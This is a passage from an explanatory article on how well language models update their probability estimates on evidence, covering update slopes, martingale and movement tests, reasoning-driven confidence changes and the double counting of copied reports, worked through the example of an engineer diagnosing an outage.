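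Igoe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they ran with and without written reasoning. They also trained three versions of Qwen on the benchmark, called Ibis0. Two write a probability as text, and the third, a classifier, outputs a number directly.

| Model | Update slope | Brier score | True hypothesis ranked above false one |
|---|---|---|---|
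| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.334 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | between 0.13 and 0.89 | 0.288 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | between 0.13 and 0.89 | 0.277 | 75% |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.41 | 0.177 | 82% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.89 | 0.193 | 77% |
| Constant 50% | none | 0.250 | 50% |

All seven slopes were below 1. The highest, 0.89, was the only one whose uncertainty range included 1, so that model's updates may be the right size. A slope of 0.13 means that updates were about eight times too large. On average, each model's updates did go in the right direction, with its figure rising after supporting results, falling after refuting ones and changing little after inconclusive ones.

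Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked hypotheses much better than chance, but always answering 50% would have given a better Brier score. Igoe and colleagues say the two models were not significantly better than this constant. Their intervals support the stronger conclusion that both models were worse, since both intervals lie entirely above 0.25, the constant's score. The main fault was that the stated probabilities were too low.

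The benchmark's design may partly explain this. In the drug data, only about 9% of measurements show a significant effect, but the designers made half of the hypotheses true. A model whose estimates reflect how rarely such experiments succeed would reasonably start with a low probability, and would score worse as a result. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their ranking worse.

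This objection applies much less to the slopes. Adding true hypotheses to the test multiplies the odds of truth in every group by about the same factor, and comparing the groups with the baseline cancels that factor. So a model can state probabilities that are too low and still change them too much in response to evidence.

The classifier has the best Brier score, but its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been. A Brier score also depends on how accurate a model's probabilities are before it gets any evidence. On the genetic hypotheses, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% with no evidence, and 16 results raised that by only 5 percentage points. Its good score there therefore shows little about how well it updates on a new result.

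### How noise exaggerates overreaction

For the models that write text, each probability in the slope calculation came from a single answer, so some of each measured update was random variation unrelated to the truth. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this pushes the slope towards zero and makes overreaction look worse than it is.

The difference between two of the engineer's repeated answers had a standard deviation of 8 points, or about 1.5 decibans. If a model's real updates have a standard deviation of 3 decibans and are exactly the right size, this much noise would reduce the measured slope from 1 to about 0.8. Averaging several answers before calculating each update would remove most of that error.

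Noise is unlikely to explain the whole result. Noise would have to make up 87% of the variation in the measured changes to produce a slope of 0.13 in a model with correct updates. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so this kind of noise does not affect its slope of 0.41.

The calculation also leaves out every case in which the figure stayed exactly the same. These made up 1% of the classifier's updates and 68% of those from the Ibis0 model with the slope of 0.89, so that model's near-perfect slope describes only about a third of its updates. If the model sometimes repeated its old figure after strong evidence, the slope doesn't reflect that underreaction.

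### Order and combination

Igoe and colleagues ran two further tests that don't need outcomes. In the order test, they placed one compelling result first, fourth, seventh or last in a sequence with the same nine neutral results. The final probability should be the same each time. The classifier ended 1.01 decibans higher when the compelling result came first, Claude Opus 5 ended 0.27 decibans lower, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no measurable difference. Written reasoning reduced the advantage of coming first by about half a deciban in both the original Qwen model and its trained version.

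These effects are small compared with the 4.3 decibans from the engineer's log. The errors in combining evidence were larger. The researchers made a mirror image of a supporting result, for example by turning a rise in gene activity into an equal fall. They showed each model the original, the mirror image and then both together. If the original adds 5 decibans on its own and the mirror image subtracts 4, the pair should add 1.

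On average, Qwen3 without reasoning missed this total by 7.5 decibans, the classifier missed it by 4.2, Claude Opus 5 by 1.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3. Weights add like this only when the items are independent given the claim, and two opposite readings of what looks like the same experiment are hardly independent. A miss of 1 or 2 decibans may therefore be defensible, but a miss of 7.5 is larger than the weight of most single pieces of evidence.

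The engineer can run both tests on her log by moving the timeouts to the top or bottom of the file, and by adding a line that supports the opposite conclusion.

### Correcting the log's 4.3 decibans

Suppose the engineer's model has an update slope of 0.4 for outages. She multiplies the stated 4.3 decibans by 0.4 to get 1.7, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.2. The corrected posterior is 69% instead of 80%. With a slope of 0.13 it would be 63%, and with 0.89 it would be 78%.

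The audit in the previous section also gave 69%, but it used the model's own likelihoods. The numbers in these examples are invented, and the match is a coincidence. The slope correction depends on three assumptions.

- **The slope comes from the same kind of question.** A slope measured on gene experiments may be wrong for server logs. Igoe and colleagues trained their classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, where it kept 58 to 86% of its improvement in calibration but practically none of its improvement in ranking. That is mildly encouraging for corrections to the scale. However, all three fields had the same share of true hypotheses, which the researchers suggest may explain it, and they didn't test whether the slope carries over.
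- **The average correction suits this log.** A model can overrate one kind of evidence and underrate another. In the drug data, Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects, by the ranking of expert biologists, and all the models gave too little to results from other drugs that work in the same way. One multiplier would shrink both kinds of update, including those that were already too small.
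- **The starting figure is sound.** The correction changes the update and leaves the prior of 60% alone. If incident reviews show that the release is to blame in only half of the outages where the model starts at 60%, the odds should start at 1. Adding 1.7 decibans then gives 60%, so the wrong prior would matter nearly as much as the oversized update.

### Intensive care

Tests in medicine suggest that the direction of the evidence can matter too. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a breathing machine. A model estimated each patient's risk of needing one within 24 hours. The researchers then kept its previous estimate fixed and made the patient's breathing measurements better or worse by matched amounts.

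| Strength of the change | Worse measurements | Better measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

Estimates from Qwen3-8B, the model used here, almost always moved in the right direction and moved further on stronger evidence. But they moved more on bad news than on good news. Part of this gap could arise because an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room available in that direction. The gap remained for moderate and strong evidence and reversed slightly for subtle evidence.

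Dividing by the available room is an imperfect correction. From 30%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 takes a perfect reasoner up to 63%, or 47% of the room above. Equally strong evidence in the other direction takes it down to 10%, or 68% of the room below. A perfect reasoner would therefore seem to favour good news at low starting estimates and bad news at high ones. With strong evidence, the model's preference for bad news was largest at the lowest starting estimates, where this effect would shrink it, so the effect can't explain that result. It could explain the much smaller gaps at high starting estimates.

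Even a real asymmetry isn't necessarily an error, because a drop in blood oxygen might be more informative to a doctor than an equal rise. The altered records describe patients who never existed, so there are no outcomes to show whether the model updated too much on bad news or too little on good news.

Zeng and Zhang used real outcomes to test how showing Qwen3-8B its own previous estimate affected the accuracy of its new one. The new estimate was less accurate than one based on the current record alone in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Seven other models, all with at most 32 billion parameters, also gave worse estimates more often than better ones when shown their previous ones. Qwen3-8B was hardly better than chance at this task to begin with, so the result may not hold for a model that is good at it.

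They then replaced the previous estimate with a number they chose. Changing that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points, although the patient's measurements were identical. A warning that the previous estimate might be wrong or out of date slightly reduced its influence, but made the answers less accurate on average. This is another reason for the engineer to get her two figures from separate conversations.

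### Choosing experiments and reading poker hands

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models overreacted to results when choosing which experiments to run next. The models worked with seven real datasets, on problems such as improving a protein or finding good conditions for a chemical reaction. After each batch of results, a second model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to be part of the best solution.

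Akke and colleagues compared these estimates with rules that a perfect reasoner's beliefs obey on average. One rule limits how far beliefs can move for a given reduction in uncertainty. The models' beliefs moved too much, most of all after the first batch of results. This happened even when the prompt replaced all the chemistry with meaningless labels, so specialist knowledge wasn't the cause. They also corrected for noise, which would otherwise make a perfect reasoner appear to overreact.

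In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared what an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, believed about a poker opponent's cards with an exact calculation. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06, which means they were nearly unrelated to the evidence.

Multiplying every update by the same slope can't correct a model that moves 3 decibans whatever evidence it sees. Such a model moves three times too far on evidence worth 1 deciban and less than a third of the way on evidence worth 10. A slope of 0.4 would shrink both updates to 1.2 decibans, which improves the first and makes the second worse.

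### News and forecasts

The main result in the other direction comes from *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025). The paper introduces EvolveCast, a set of 1,613 pairs, each containing a forecasting question and a news item. The questions come from Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events. Small open models gave a probability with and without the news, and the researchers compared the change with the change in the crowd's forecast. They call the models' shifts "heavily underresponsive".

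Yuan and colleagues prefer the crowd to the final outcome as a benchmark because an outcome can make a reasonable forecast look wrong, as when an event given a 10% chance happens. This is a sound objection to judging a single forecast by its outcome, but it matters little for a slope fitted to thousands of updates, because across that many, unlikely events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. The crowd's own updates may also be too large or too small.

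The comparison has other problems. The crowd's change runs from the day someone posted the question to the day of the news item, so it can include weeks of other news, while the model gets only one item. The correct change for that item could easily be smaller than the crowd's total change. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which hides small changes.

However, the researchers also rescale the crowd's probabilities, so that a rise from 60% to 80% becomes a rise from about 57% to 66%. This makes the crowd's movements look smaller and should make the models seem more responsive by comparison.

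Jhang also notes that the main text doesn't directly compare the size of the models' movements with the crowd's. It reports squared error, which is the same whether a movement is 10 points too small or 10 points too big. The evidence for underreaction is therefore weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Models | Evidence | What counts as the right size | Updates |
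|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igoe and colleagues | Two leading models; Qwen3 and trained versions | Biology results | Outcomes | Too large |
| Akke and colleagues | Five leading models | Results of chosen experiments | Rules for a perfect reasoner | Too large |
| Ilanyan and Jain | Llama-3.1-70B | Play in poker | Exact calculation | Too large, nearly unrelated to evidence |
| Zeng and Zhang | Qwen3-8B | Altered patient measurements | Matched change in the other direction | Larger for bad news |
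| Yuan and colleagues | Models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | News items | Change in a crowd's forecast | Too small |

Differences in the strength of the evidence might explain why some of these results disagree. Akke and colleagues cite experiments in which people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, and others in which language models also overreact to weak signals. Much of the evidence in EDB-Bio is weak. In the drug data, 88% of the results were inconclusive. EvolveCast chose news items from times when forecasters were commenting on a question, so its evidence may be stronger. A model whose updates vary too little with the strength of the evidence could therefore overreact in EDB-Bio and underreact in EvolveCast. These studies don't settle whether this happens, because none of them gave the same models both kinds of task.

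The verdict also depends on how the figures are obtained. Noise in single answers looks like overreaction, and a coarse scale can make a model look unresponsive. The models in EvolveCast are also far smaller and older than Claude Opus 5.

A current leading model reading a log is more likely to overreact than underreact. Two studies found overreaction in recent leading models, and one of them checked against outcomes. The engineer can measure this by asking the model for the probability of a faulty release with and without the log for each of her 200 past outages. Sorting the outages into five bands of starting probability and five sizes of update would leave only about eight in each group, so logistic regression would work better. This standard method would predict the log odds of a faulty release from the starting log odds and the stated update. The slope is the number by which it multiplies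 the update.

If the stated updates have a standard deviation of about 4 decibans, 200 outages would be enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.3. A measured slope of 0.4 would then show that the model overreacts, but the corrected posterior for her log could still be anywhere from 62% to 75%.

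## Testing updates when no outcome is known

To fit an update slope, the engineer needs outages whose causes somebody later established. Many questions are never settled. Her company may have overwritten the server records before anyone reviewed them, and no future event will show whether last year's change of database supplier was wise. The rules of probability still limit how a reasoner's confidence may change in such cases, because they limit what it can expect its later confidence to be.

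### Expecting to be surer tomorrow

A model that expects its confidence to rise should raise it now. For example, if it writes 60% for the release and adds that the log is sure to bring the figure to 80%, it should already have written 80%.

A reasoner can think a rise likely only if it also allows for a fall. In the imagined population of 100 outages, 60 came with a log like the engineer's, and the posterior for those was 80%. Releases caused 12 of the other 40, so the posterior without such a log is 30%. Before anyone opens the log, the model has a 60% chance of going up 20 points and a 40% chance of going down 30:

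$$0.6 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 60\%$$

A reasoner's expected future probability must equal its present one, which is called the martingale property. Akke and colleagues put it as a rule that the direction of an update must be unpredictable, which is slightly too strong. Only the average change has to be zero. For example, a reasoner's probability of 95% will usually rise slightly and occasionally fall sharply, and the larger size of the falls offsets their rarity.

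The expectation here is the reasoner's own, so an average over real cases can approximate it only if the cases are the kind the reasoner had reason to expect. If the engineer shows the model only logs that support the hypothesis, its stated confidence will rise on average even if it updates perfectly. She therefore has to include every outage, whatever its log contains.

### Two tests from one rule

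If the model's figure is $p_0$ before the evidence and $p_1$ after it, the update $p_1 - p_0$ should average zero among cases with the same $p_0$. If the engineer plots each update against its starting figure and fits a straight line, the line should be flat and lie at zero. An upward slope means that high figures tend to rise and low ones to fall. A downward slope means that figures tend to move back towards the middle.

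Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive another test from the same rule. They measure movement by the squared change in probability and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Because $p_1$ averages out to $p_0$,

$$E[(p_1-p_0)^2] = E[p_1^2] - p_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0) - E[p_1(1-p_1)]$$

Average squared movement therefore equals the average fall in uncertainty. For the log, squared movement averages 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.24 to an average of 0.18. A reasoner that keeps changing its mind without becoming more certain is updating more than its evidence justifies.

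The two tests are closely related. For a single update, the excess movement (movement minus the fall in uncertainty) is $(2p_0-1)(p_0-p_1)$, which is positive when the figure moves back towards 50%. If the average update is zero, the average excess is exactly −2 times the gradient times the variance of the starting figures. In that case, the engineer would reach the same conclusion from either test on before-and-after pairs. Akke and colleagues found downward gradients and excess movement in their models at every step, but the agreement adds little to either result.

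Each test also misses some faults. When the starting figure is 50%, the excess is zero whatever the updated figure is, so a model that always went from 50% to 75% would pass the movement test. A model that added 10 points to every figure would have a gradient of zero and so pass the gradient test. The engineer should look first at the simple average of the updates, which would reveal both faults because it would be 25 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

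### What one path can show

The movement test is most useful on a series of figures, because movement adds up with each change. Suppose the model's confidence goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50% and then to 80% as the engineer adds files. The movement is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.17. Uncertainty falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. The movement is nearly twice what the fall in uncertainty accounts for.

Movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average, so a difference between them in a single case proves nothing. In a 2019 working-paper version, Augenblick and Rabin give a perfect reasoner two signals, each correct three times out of four. The reasoner starts at 50%. When the signals disagree, which happens three times in eight, its confidence moves 25 points and then returns to 50%, for a movement of 0.125 and no reduction. When they agree, it ends at 90% or 10%, with a movement of 0.085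 and a reduction of 0.16. Over all the possibilities, movement and reduction both average 0.1.

A single path counts as evidence only if it is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a reasoner that starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. Their numerical work suggests that the true threshold is nearer 1.31, which would take eight or nine swings between 30% and 70% to reach.

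A single path cannot prove that confidence moves too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who wins the election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, so an observer's confidence can rise from 50% to 100% with almost no squared movement. This is rational because a gaffe on any of those days would have cut the observer's confidence to zero. A model whose confidence rises slightly with each line may be just as rational. The engineer has reason to worry only if she checks many such climbs and never finds a sharp drop.

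Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across the dataset before relying on the standard statistical test. At 0.06 per update, that takes 50 outages. They also report that forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, whereas the movement of prices in a large betting market was close to the fall in uncertainty.

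### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the gradient test to chain of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Some questions asked for forecasts of real events, some took opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite counterarguments, and some asked whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

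The models gave no percentages. GPT-4o acted as a judge, reading the reasoning and assigning a probability to the claim at the start and after each step. The researchers then fitted

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the probability before the step and $\Delta b$ is the change. The Martingale Score is the gradient, $\beta_1$. The researchers read a positive score as belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leaning regardless of evidence.

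Testing six models in three fields with three sets of instructions gave 54 chain-of-thought setups. The score was positive in 51 and significantly positive in 48. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the forum's opinions. A score of 0.1 means that a starting figure 10 points above another gets an update that is 1 point higher on average. The scores are per step, so small effects can add up. If figures move away from 50%, five steps at 0.037 would take 80% to about 86%.

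When two copies of a model debated opposite sides of a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 were slightly negative.

He and colleagues also linked the score to accuracy. Forecasting setups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under that, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one above it. This is useful evidence that the gradient measures something harmful. But the comparison ignores the sign of the Martingale Score, so it treats entrenchment and its opposite alike. Poor starting figures would also give a poor Brier score, however well the model updated. The researchers acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link for paper reviews.

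One of the three sets of instructions told the model to argue only for its existing belief. If the score measures entrenchment, this instruction should raise it. In forecasting, it did. The average score across the six models was 0.062 with the instruction and 0.031 with no instruction. In paper reviews, however, the same instruction produced all three negative scores.

### What else tilts the line

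Random scatter in the first figure tilts the line downwards. If the model would write 60% on average but happens to write 68%, its next figure will probably be lower, even if nothing has changed. Akke and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner then has an expected gradient of

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scatter and $V$ is the variance of the underlying starting figures. They simulated such a reasoner with about as much noise as in their own data. It scored −0.035, which looks like overreaction. Their correction uses the belief from one step earlier as a stand-in for the noisy starting figure, since its noise is unrelated to the noise in the update. The corrected score was 0.002.

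Noise of this size is common. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two runs of the same small forecasting model gave forecasts that differed by 6 points on average. With the engineer's scatter of 4.6 points and starting figures with a standard deviation of 20 points, the false gradient would be −0.05. Averaging ten answers would shrink it to about −0.005.

Noise can't explain the positive scores, because it pushes scores in the negative direction. But they can arise if the model's first figures are too close to 50%. Suppose a model writes 60% when 70% is justified and 40% when 30% is justified, and its reasoning then brings it to the right value each time. High figures rise by 10 points and low ones fall by 10, so the gradient is +1. Every update is an improvement, so this isn't entrenchment. A gradient of 0.1 requires only one-point errors, such as writing 60% when 61% is justified and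 40% when 39% is justified.

Some evidence suggests that language models' forecasts are too cautious. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with betting-market prices for events that went on to happen, and the models usually gave lower probabilities. Forecasts from Llama 4 Scout, which He and colleagues also tested, rarely approached 100% even when the market price did, although the prompt included market data. Choosing only events that happened exaggerates the difference, because a better-informed forecaster tends to give those events higher probabilities.

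Stating every figure, first and last, too close to 50% has a similar effect. *Divisible Updating*, a work of economic theory, describes reasoners whose stated beliefs violate the martingale property although the "shadow" beliefs behind them satisfy it. For example, a perfect reasoner that always writes down half of its true log odds writes 55.1% for a true 60%. After the log it writes 66.7% or 39.6%, with an expected value of 55.8%. Together with the mirror-image case at 40%, this gives a gradient of +0.15, higher than the average for any of the three fields.

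The judge, GPT-4o, is told to give its own probability "as an independent third-party observer", not to estimate how confident the model sounds, so the score may partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to persuasive text. GPT-4o also filled in all the figures in one reply, with the whole chain of reasoning in view, so its first figure has the same weakness as any prior that a model reconstructs afterwards. If that figure leans towards where the reasoning will end up, higher starting figures will tend to be followed by rises. With starting figures that have a standard deviation of 25 points and updates that have one of 15, a lean of one-tenth of the way gives a perfect reasoner a score of about +0.03.

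Two people who repeated the judge's task on about 20 questions each mostly agreed with it (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72). But they followed the same procedure, so their agreement doesn't rule out this error.

| What is happening | Gradient | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The model clings to its first view | Up | On similar questions with known answers, later figures are overconfident |
| First figures are too close to 50% | Up | On similar questions with known answers, first figures are underconfident |
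| The first figure leans towards the conclusion | Up | The gradient shrinks when the first figure comes from a separate conversation |
| The model overreacts to evidence | Down | The gradient stays down after averaging many answers |
| The figures scatter at random | Down | The gradient moves towards zero after averaging many answers |

A gradient that remains after averaging shows that the figures are inconsistent over time. The first two rows of the table show why it can't identify the cause without some known outcomes. The engineer was trying to do without these, but she can use outcomes from similar outages that were resolved.

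Akke and colleagues found downward corrected gradients, the opposite of the Martingale Score results. They suggest that models entrench when they reason without data and overreact when data arrive. That is plausible, because their models received new experimental results at every step, while the models in He's study received no new data. But the two studies also used different models and judges, so the explanation remains untested.

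### Asking a model the same question again and again

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, read token probabilities directly instead of using a judge. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, two small open models, to write a series of answers to one multiple-choice question, each on its own line. Before each new answer, they recorded the model's probability for every option, given the answers it had already written.

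A model's own answers contain no new information about the world. The probabilities may change within a single run, depending on which answers come up, but each option's average probability over many runs should stay at its starting value. On an everyday-knowledge question, Llama's averages drifted for about five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five answers from separate, ordinary calls removed most of the drift.

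Figures that settle are only weak reassurance because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a constant average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. The settled figures can also be worse than the original ones. Llama got 78% of one set of everyday-knowledge questions right when asked directly, but 50% when the researchers took its answers from the long series. The instructions contained a sample series of mixed letters, which may have encouraged the model to vary its answers, although the researchers say it used the sample only for layout.

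The results in *From Drift to Coherence* are more mixed than the conference's lay summary, which claims that stabilized figures "drastically improve" calibration. With five ordinary answers in the prompt, Llama's expected calibration error fell from 25 to 13 points on one set of questions, stayed at 13 on another, and rose from 11 to 20 on the everyday-knowledge set. Further training against drift, combined with the five answers, lowered the error on all three. The paper itself says that reducing violations of the martingale property doesn't steadily improve calibration.

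If the engineer's model answers 60%, 72%, 78%, 80% and 80% to the same question in one conversation, the repeated 80% shows only that its answer has stopped changing, and the series gives no reason to think 80% is a better answer than 60%.

### Confidence that rises through reasoning alone

Suppose the engineer gives the model the log, gets an answer of 60%, and asks it to think for longer. The model writes two pages and ends at 80%, a rise of 4.3 decibans with no new evidence. An ideal Bayesian would be mistaken to make this change, because it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and can't learn anything by thinking.

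No real reasoner is in that position. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking argued that a theory of belief for actual people has to drop this assumption, since people learn by working things out as well as by looking. I. J. Good wrote about probabilities that change through thought alone, using chess as an example. A player can see the whole board, yet ten minutes of analysis can properly change their confidence of winning.

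*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the idea precise with a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, then revises those probabilities as it computes. The standard it must meet is adapted from the betting argument for the rules of probability. No bettor with a practical method of calculation can make unlimited profits by betting at the procedure's probabilities while risking a limited sum. The paper proves that, in the long run, the present probability such a procedure gives a statement matches its expected value for the later probability.

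The martingale property still applies approximately when the only new information comes from computation. Before calculating a distant digit of pi, a reasoner might give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Afterwards its confidence will be either 0% or 100%, but the average over many such digits will still be about 10%.

So reasoning can justify a rise in confidence only if it could also have produced a fall. If the model starts at 60% and both its initial and final figures are accurate, it can reach 90% on at most two questions in three. The engineer can check whether it exceeds that limit. If it goes from 60% to 90% on nine questions out of ten, the final figures average at least 81%, even if the tenth falls to zero. Either the 60% was too low or the 90% is too high, and she needs some known outcomes to tell which.

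She can also look for a step in the model's reasoning that justifies the increase. Suppose the model subtracts two times in the log and finds that the timeouts began 40 seconds after the new code reached the server. This step can justify an increase, because the figure should have dropped if the subtraction had shown that the timeouts began before the code arrived. Repeating why releases often cause outages can't justify any increase, because the explanation would be the same whatever the log contained.

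The ProteinWorld puzzles produced both justified and unjustified increases in confidence. Gemma 4 31B reasoned its way to the exact posterior, and the 12 decibans this added were all justified because the model only had to calculate. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a simulation, which left it far too confident in one protein.

On questions that no formula can settle, the gains are smaller. In a study by He and colleagues, reasoning moved figures slightly closer to the truth on average. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models with special training in long reasoning, had the least entrenchment, and its updates were the most likely to move towards the truth. When the researchers told models to argue for one side only, reasoning brought them no closer to the truth. This supports the idea that reasoning is useful only if it can favour either side. The researchers did not study long-reasoning models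 systematically, and all six models are now old.

A model's answer depends heavily on the reasoning it happens to write, so the engineer can test a particular rise by running the reasoning again from the start. If three new runs end at 80%, 78% and 83%, the two pages probably contain something the model can find reliably, although it could be making the same mistake each time. If they end at 80%, 45% and 65%, the average is 63%, and most of the 20-point rise was luck.

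## Evidence that is repeated, dependent or mere pressure

After the first log, the engineer usually also pastes in an alert from a monitoring tool and then a colleague's summary of the outage, and the model's confidence that the release was to blame goes up each time. But if the timeouts in the log triggered the alert, and the colleague wrote the summary from the same log, the model has received one piece of evidence three times, and only the first increase was justified.

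### What three agreeing reports are worth

Suppose three monitoring tools each indicate whether the release caused an outage, and each is right 65% of the time whether or not it did. When one tool identifies the release as the cause, the likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, which raises confidence from 50% to 65%.

The engineer can multiply by 1.86 again for the second tool only if the two tools are conditionally independent. This means that for somebody who already knew the true cause, one tool's verdict would be no help in predicting the other's:

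$$P(E_1, E_2\mid H) = P(E_1\mid H)\,P(E_2\mid H)$$

The same must hold when H is false. Conditionally independent tools still tend to agree, because both respond to the same cause. If H starts at 50%, the chance that one tool identifies the release as the cause rises from 50% to 54.5% once the other has done so. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence that two reports share a source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) also notes that independent evidence can produce nearly identical reports. Conditional independence fails when the tools share a cause of error, such as a faulty clock.

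If the three tools are conditionally independent and all identify the release as the cause, the combined ratio is 1.86 cubed, or 6.4, and the justified confidence is 86%. If two of them only copy the third, the justified confidence is still 65%.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose all three tools read one data feed, which points to the right cause 74.9% of the time, and each tool misreads the feed 19.9% of the time. Each tool is still right 65% of the time, but the correlation between any two tools being right is now 0.3. All three point to the release with probability 0.387 if it was at fault and 0.135 if it wasn't. The ratio is 2.87, which gives 74%. Even a hundred tools reading that feed could never justify more than 75%, because their agreement could only establish which cause the feed points to, and the feed is wrong about a quarter of the time.

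| Correlation between the tools | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Justified confidence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% |

A reasoner that treats three copies of a report as independent will write 86% for claims that are true 65% of the time, and with ten copies it will write 99.8%. The opposite mistake, writing 65% where three independent reports justify 86%, adds the same average penalty under the Brier score as writing 86% where 65% is justified.

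The engineer can roughly estimate the correlation from her 200 past outages. If two tools are each right 65% of the time, both should be right in 42% of outages if they are independent and in 49% if their correlation is 0.3. With 200 outages the margin of error is about 7 points, so she could detect strong dependence but could easily miss a correlation of 0.3.

### Telling a model to count each source once

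One remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested that instruction on 2,976 constructed cases, using the reliability and the four levels of correlation in the table above. Each case had three reports from each of two sources, and a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. The prompt stated the reports' reliability, their correlation and the source of each, so every case had one exact answer.

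Without any instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol came within 0.1 points of the exact answer in all but one or two of the 2,976 cases. The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how this changed the mean squared distance from the exact answer. Positive numbers mean that the instruction made the answers less accurate.

| Correlation | Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | gpt-6-luna |
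|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.044 | +0.030 | −0.014 |
| 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.007 | no clear change |
| 0.6 | +0.012 | −0.010 | no clear change |
| 1 | 0 | −0.030 | no clear change |

The two strong models followed the instruction perfectly, which hurt their accuracy when the reports were independent because they discarded four good reports out of six. Their mean squared error was 0.044, which corresponds to a typical miss of 21 points.

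Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three full copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports, so the instruction corrected a real fault when the reports were copies. At low correlations, it did more harm than good. Without the instruction, the smaller gpt-6-luna repeated the starting probability in more than half of its answers. With the instruction, its answers on independent reports got closer to the truth, even though they almost never matched the answer the instruction called for, except where that answer was the starting probability.

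Shao and colleagues also tried a vaguer note, telling models that copies add nothing and warning them against counting too much or too little. The note made no model noticeably worse at any level, but on full copies it reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

The results for single models are descriptive, because the preregistered tests were of averages across all four models. The prompts also supplied figures, such as the exact correlation, that an engineer usually has to guess. When the researchers replaced the exact correlation with a verbal description and withheld the related figures, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and gpt-6.1-sol in 435. Both had previously matched all 998. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the exact answer still depended on the withheld figures.

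### When the model has to notice the copies

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. It then tested four models on false claims about invented people, which the models could not check against their own knowledge. The models answered true or false instead of giving probabilities.

| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
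|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Llama and phi4 treated reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected, accepting 0% of claims. Three reprints of one story should count as one report, and the model had accepted 64% of claims based on one report, so 0% is too low. The count-once instruction did similar damage to stronger models. All four models are now old, and current ones may do better.

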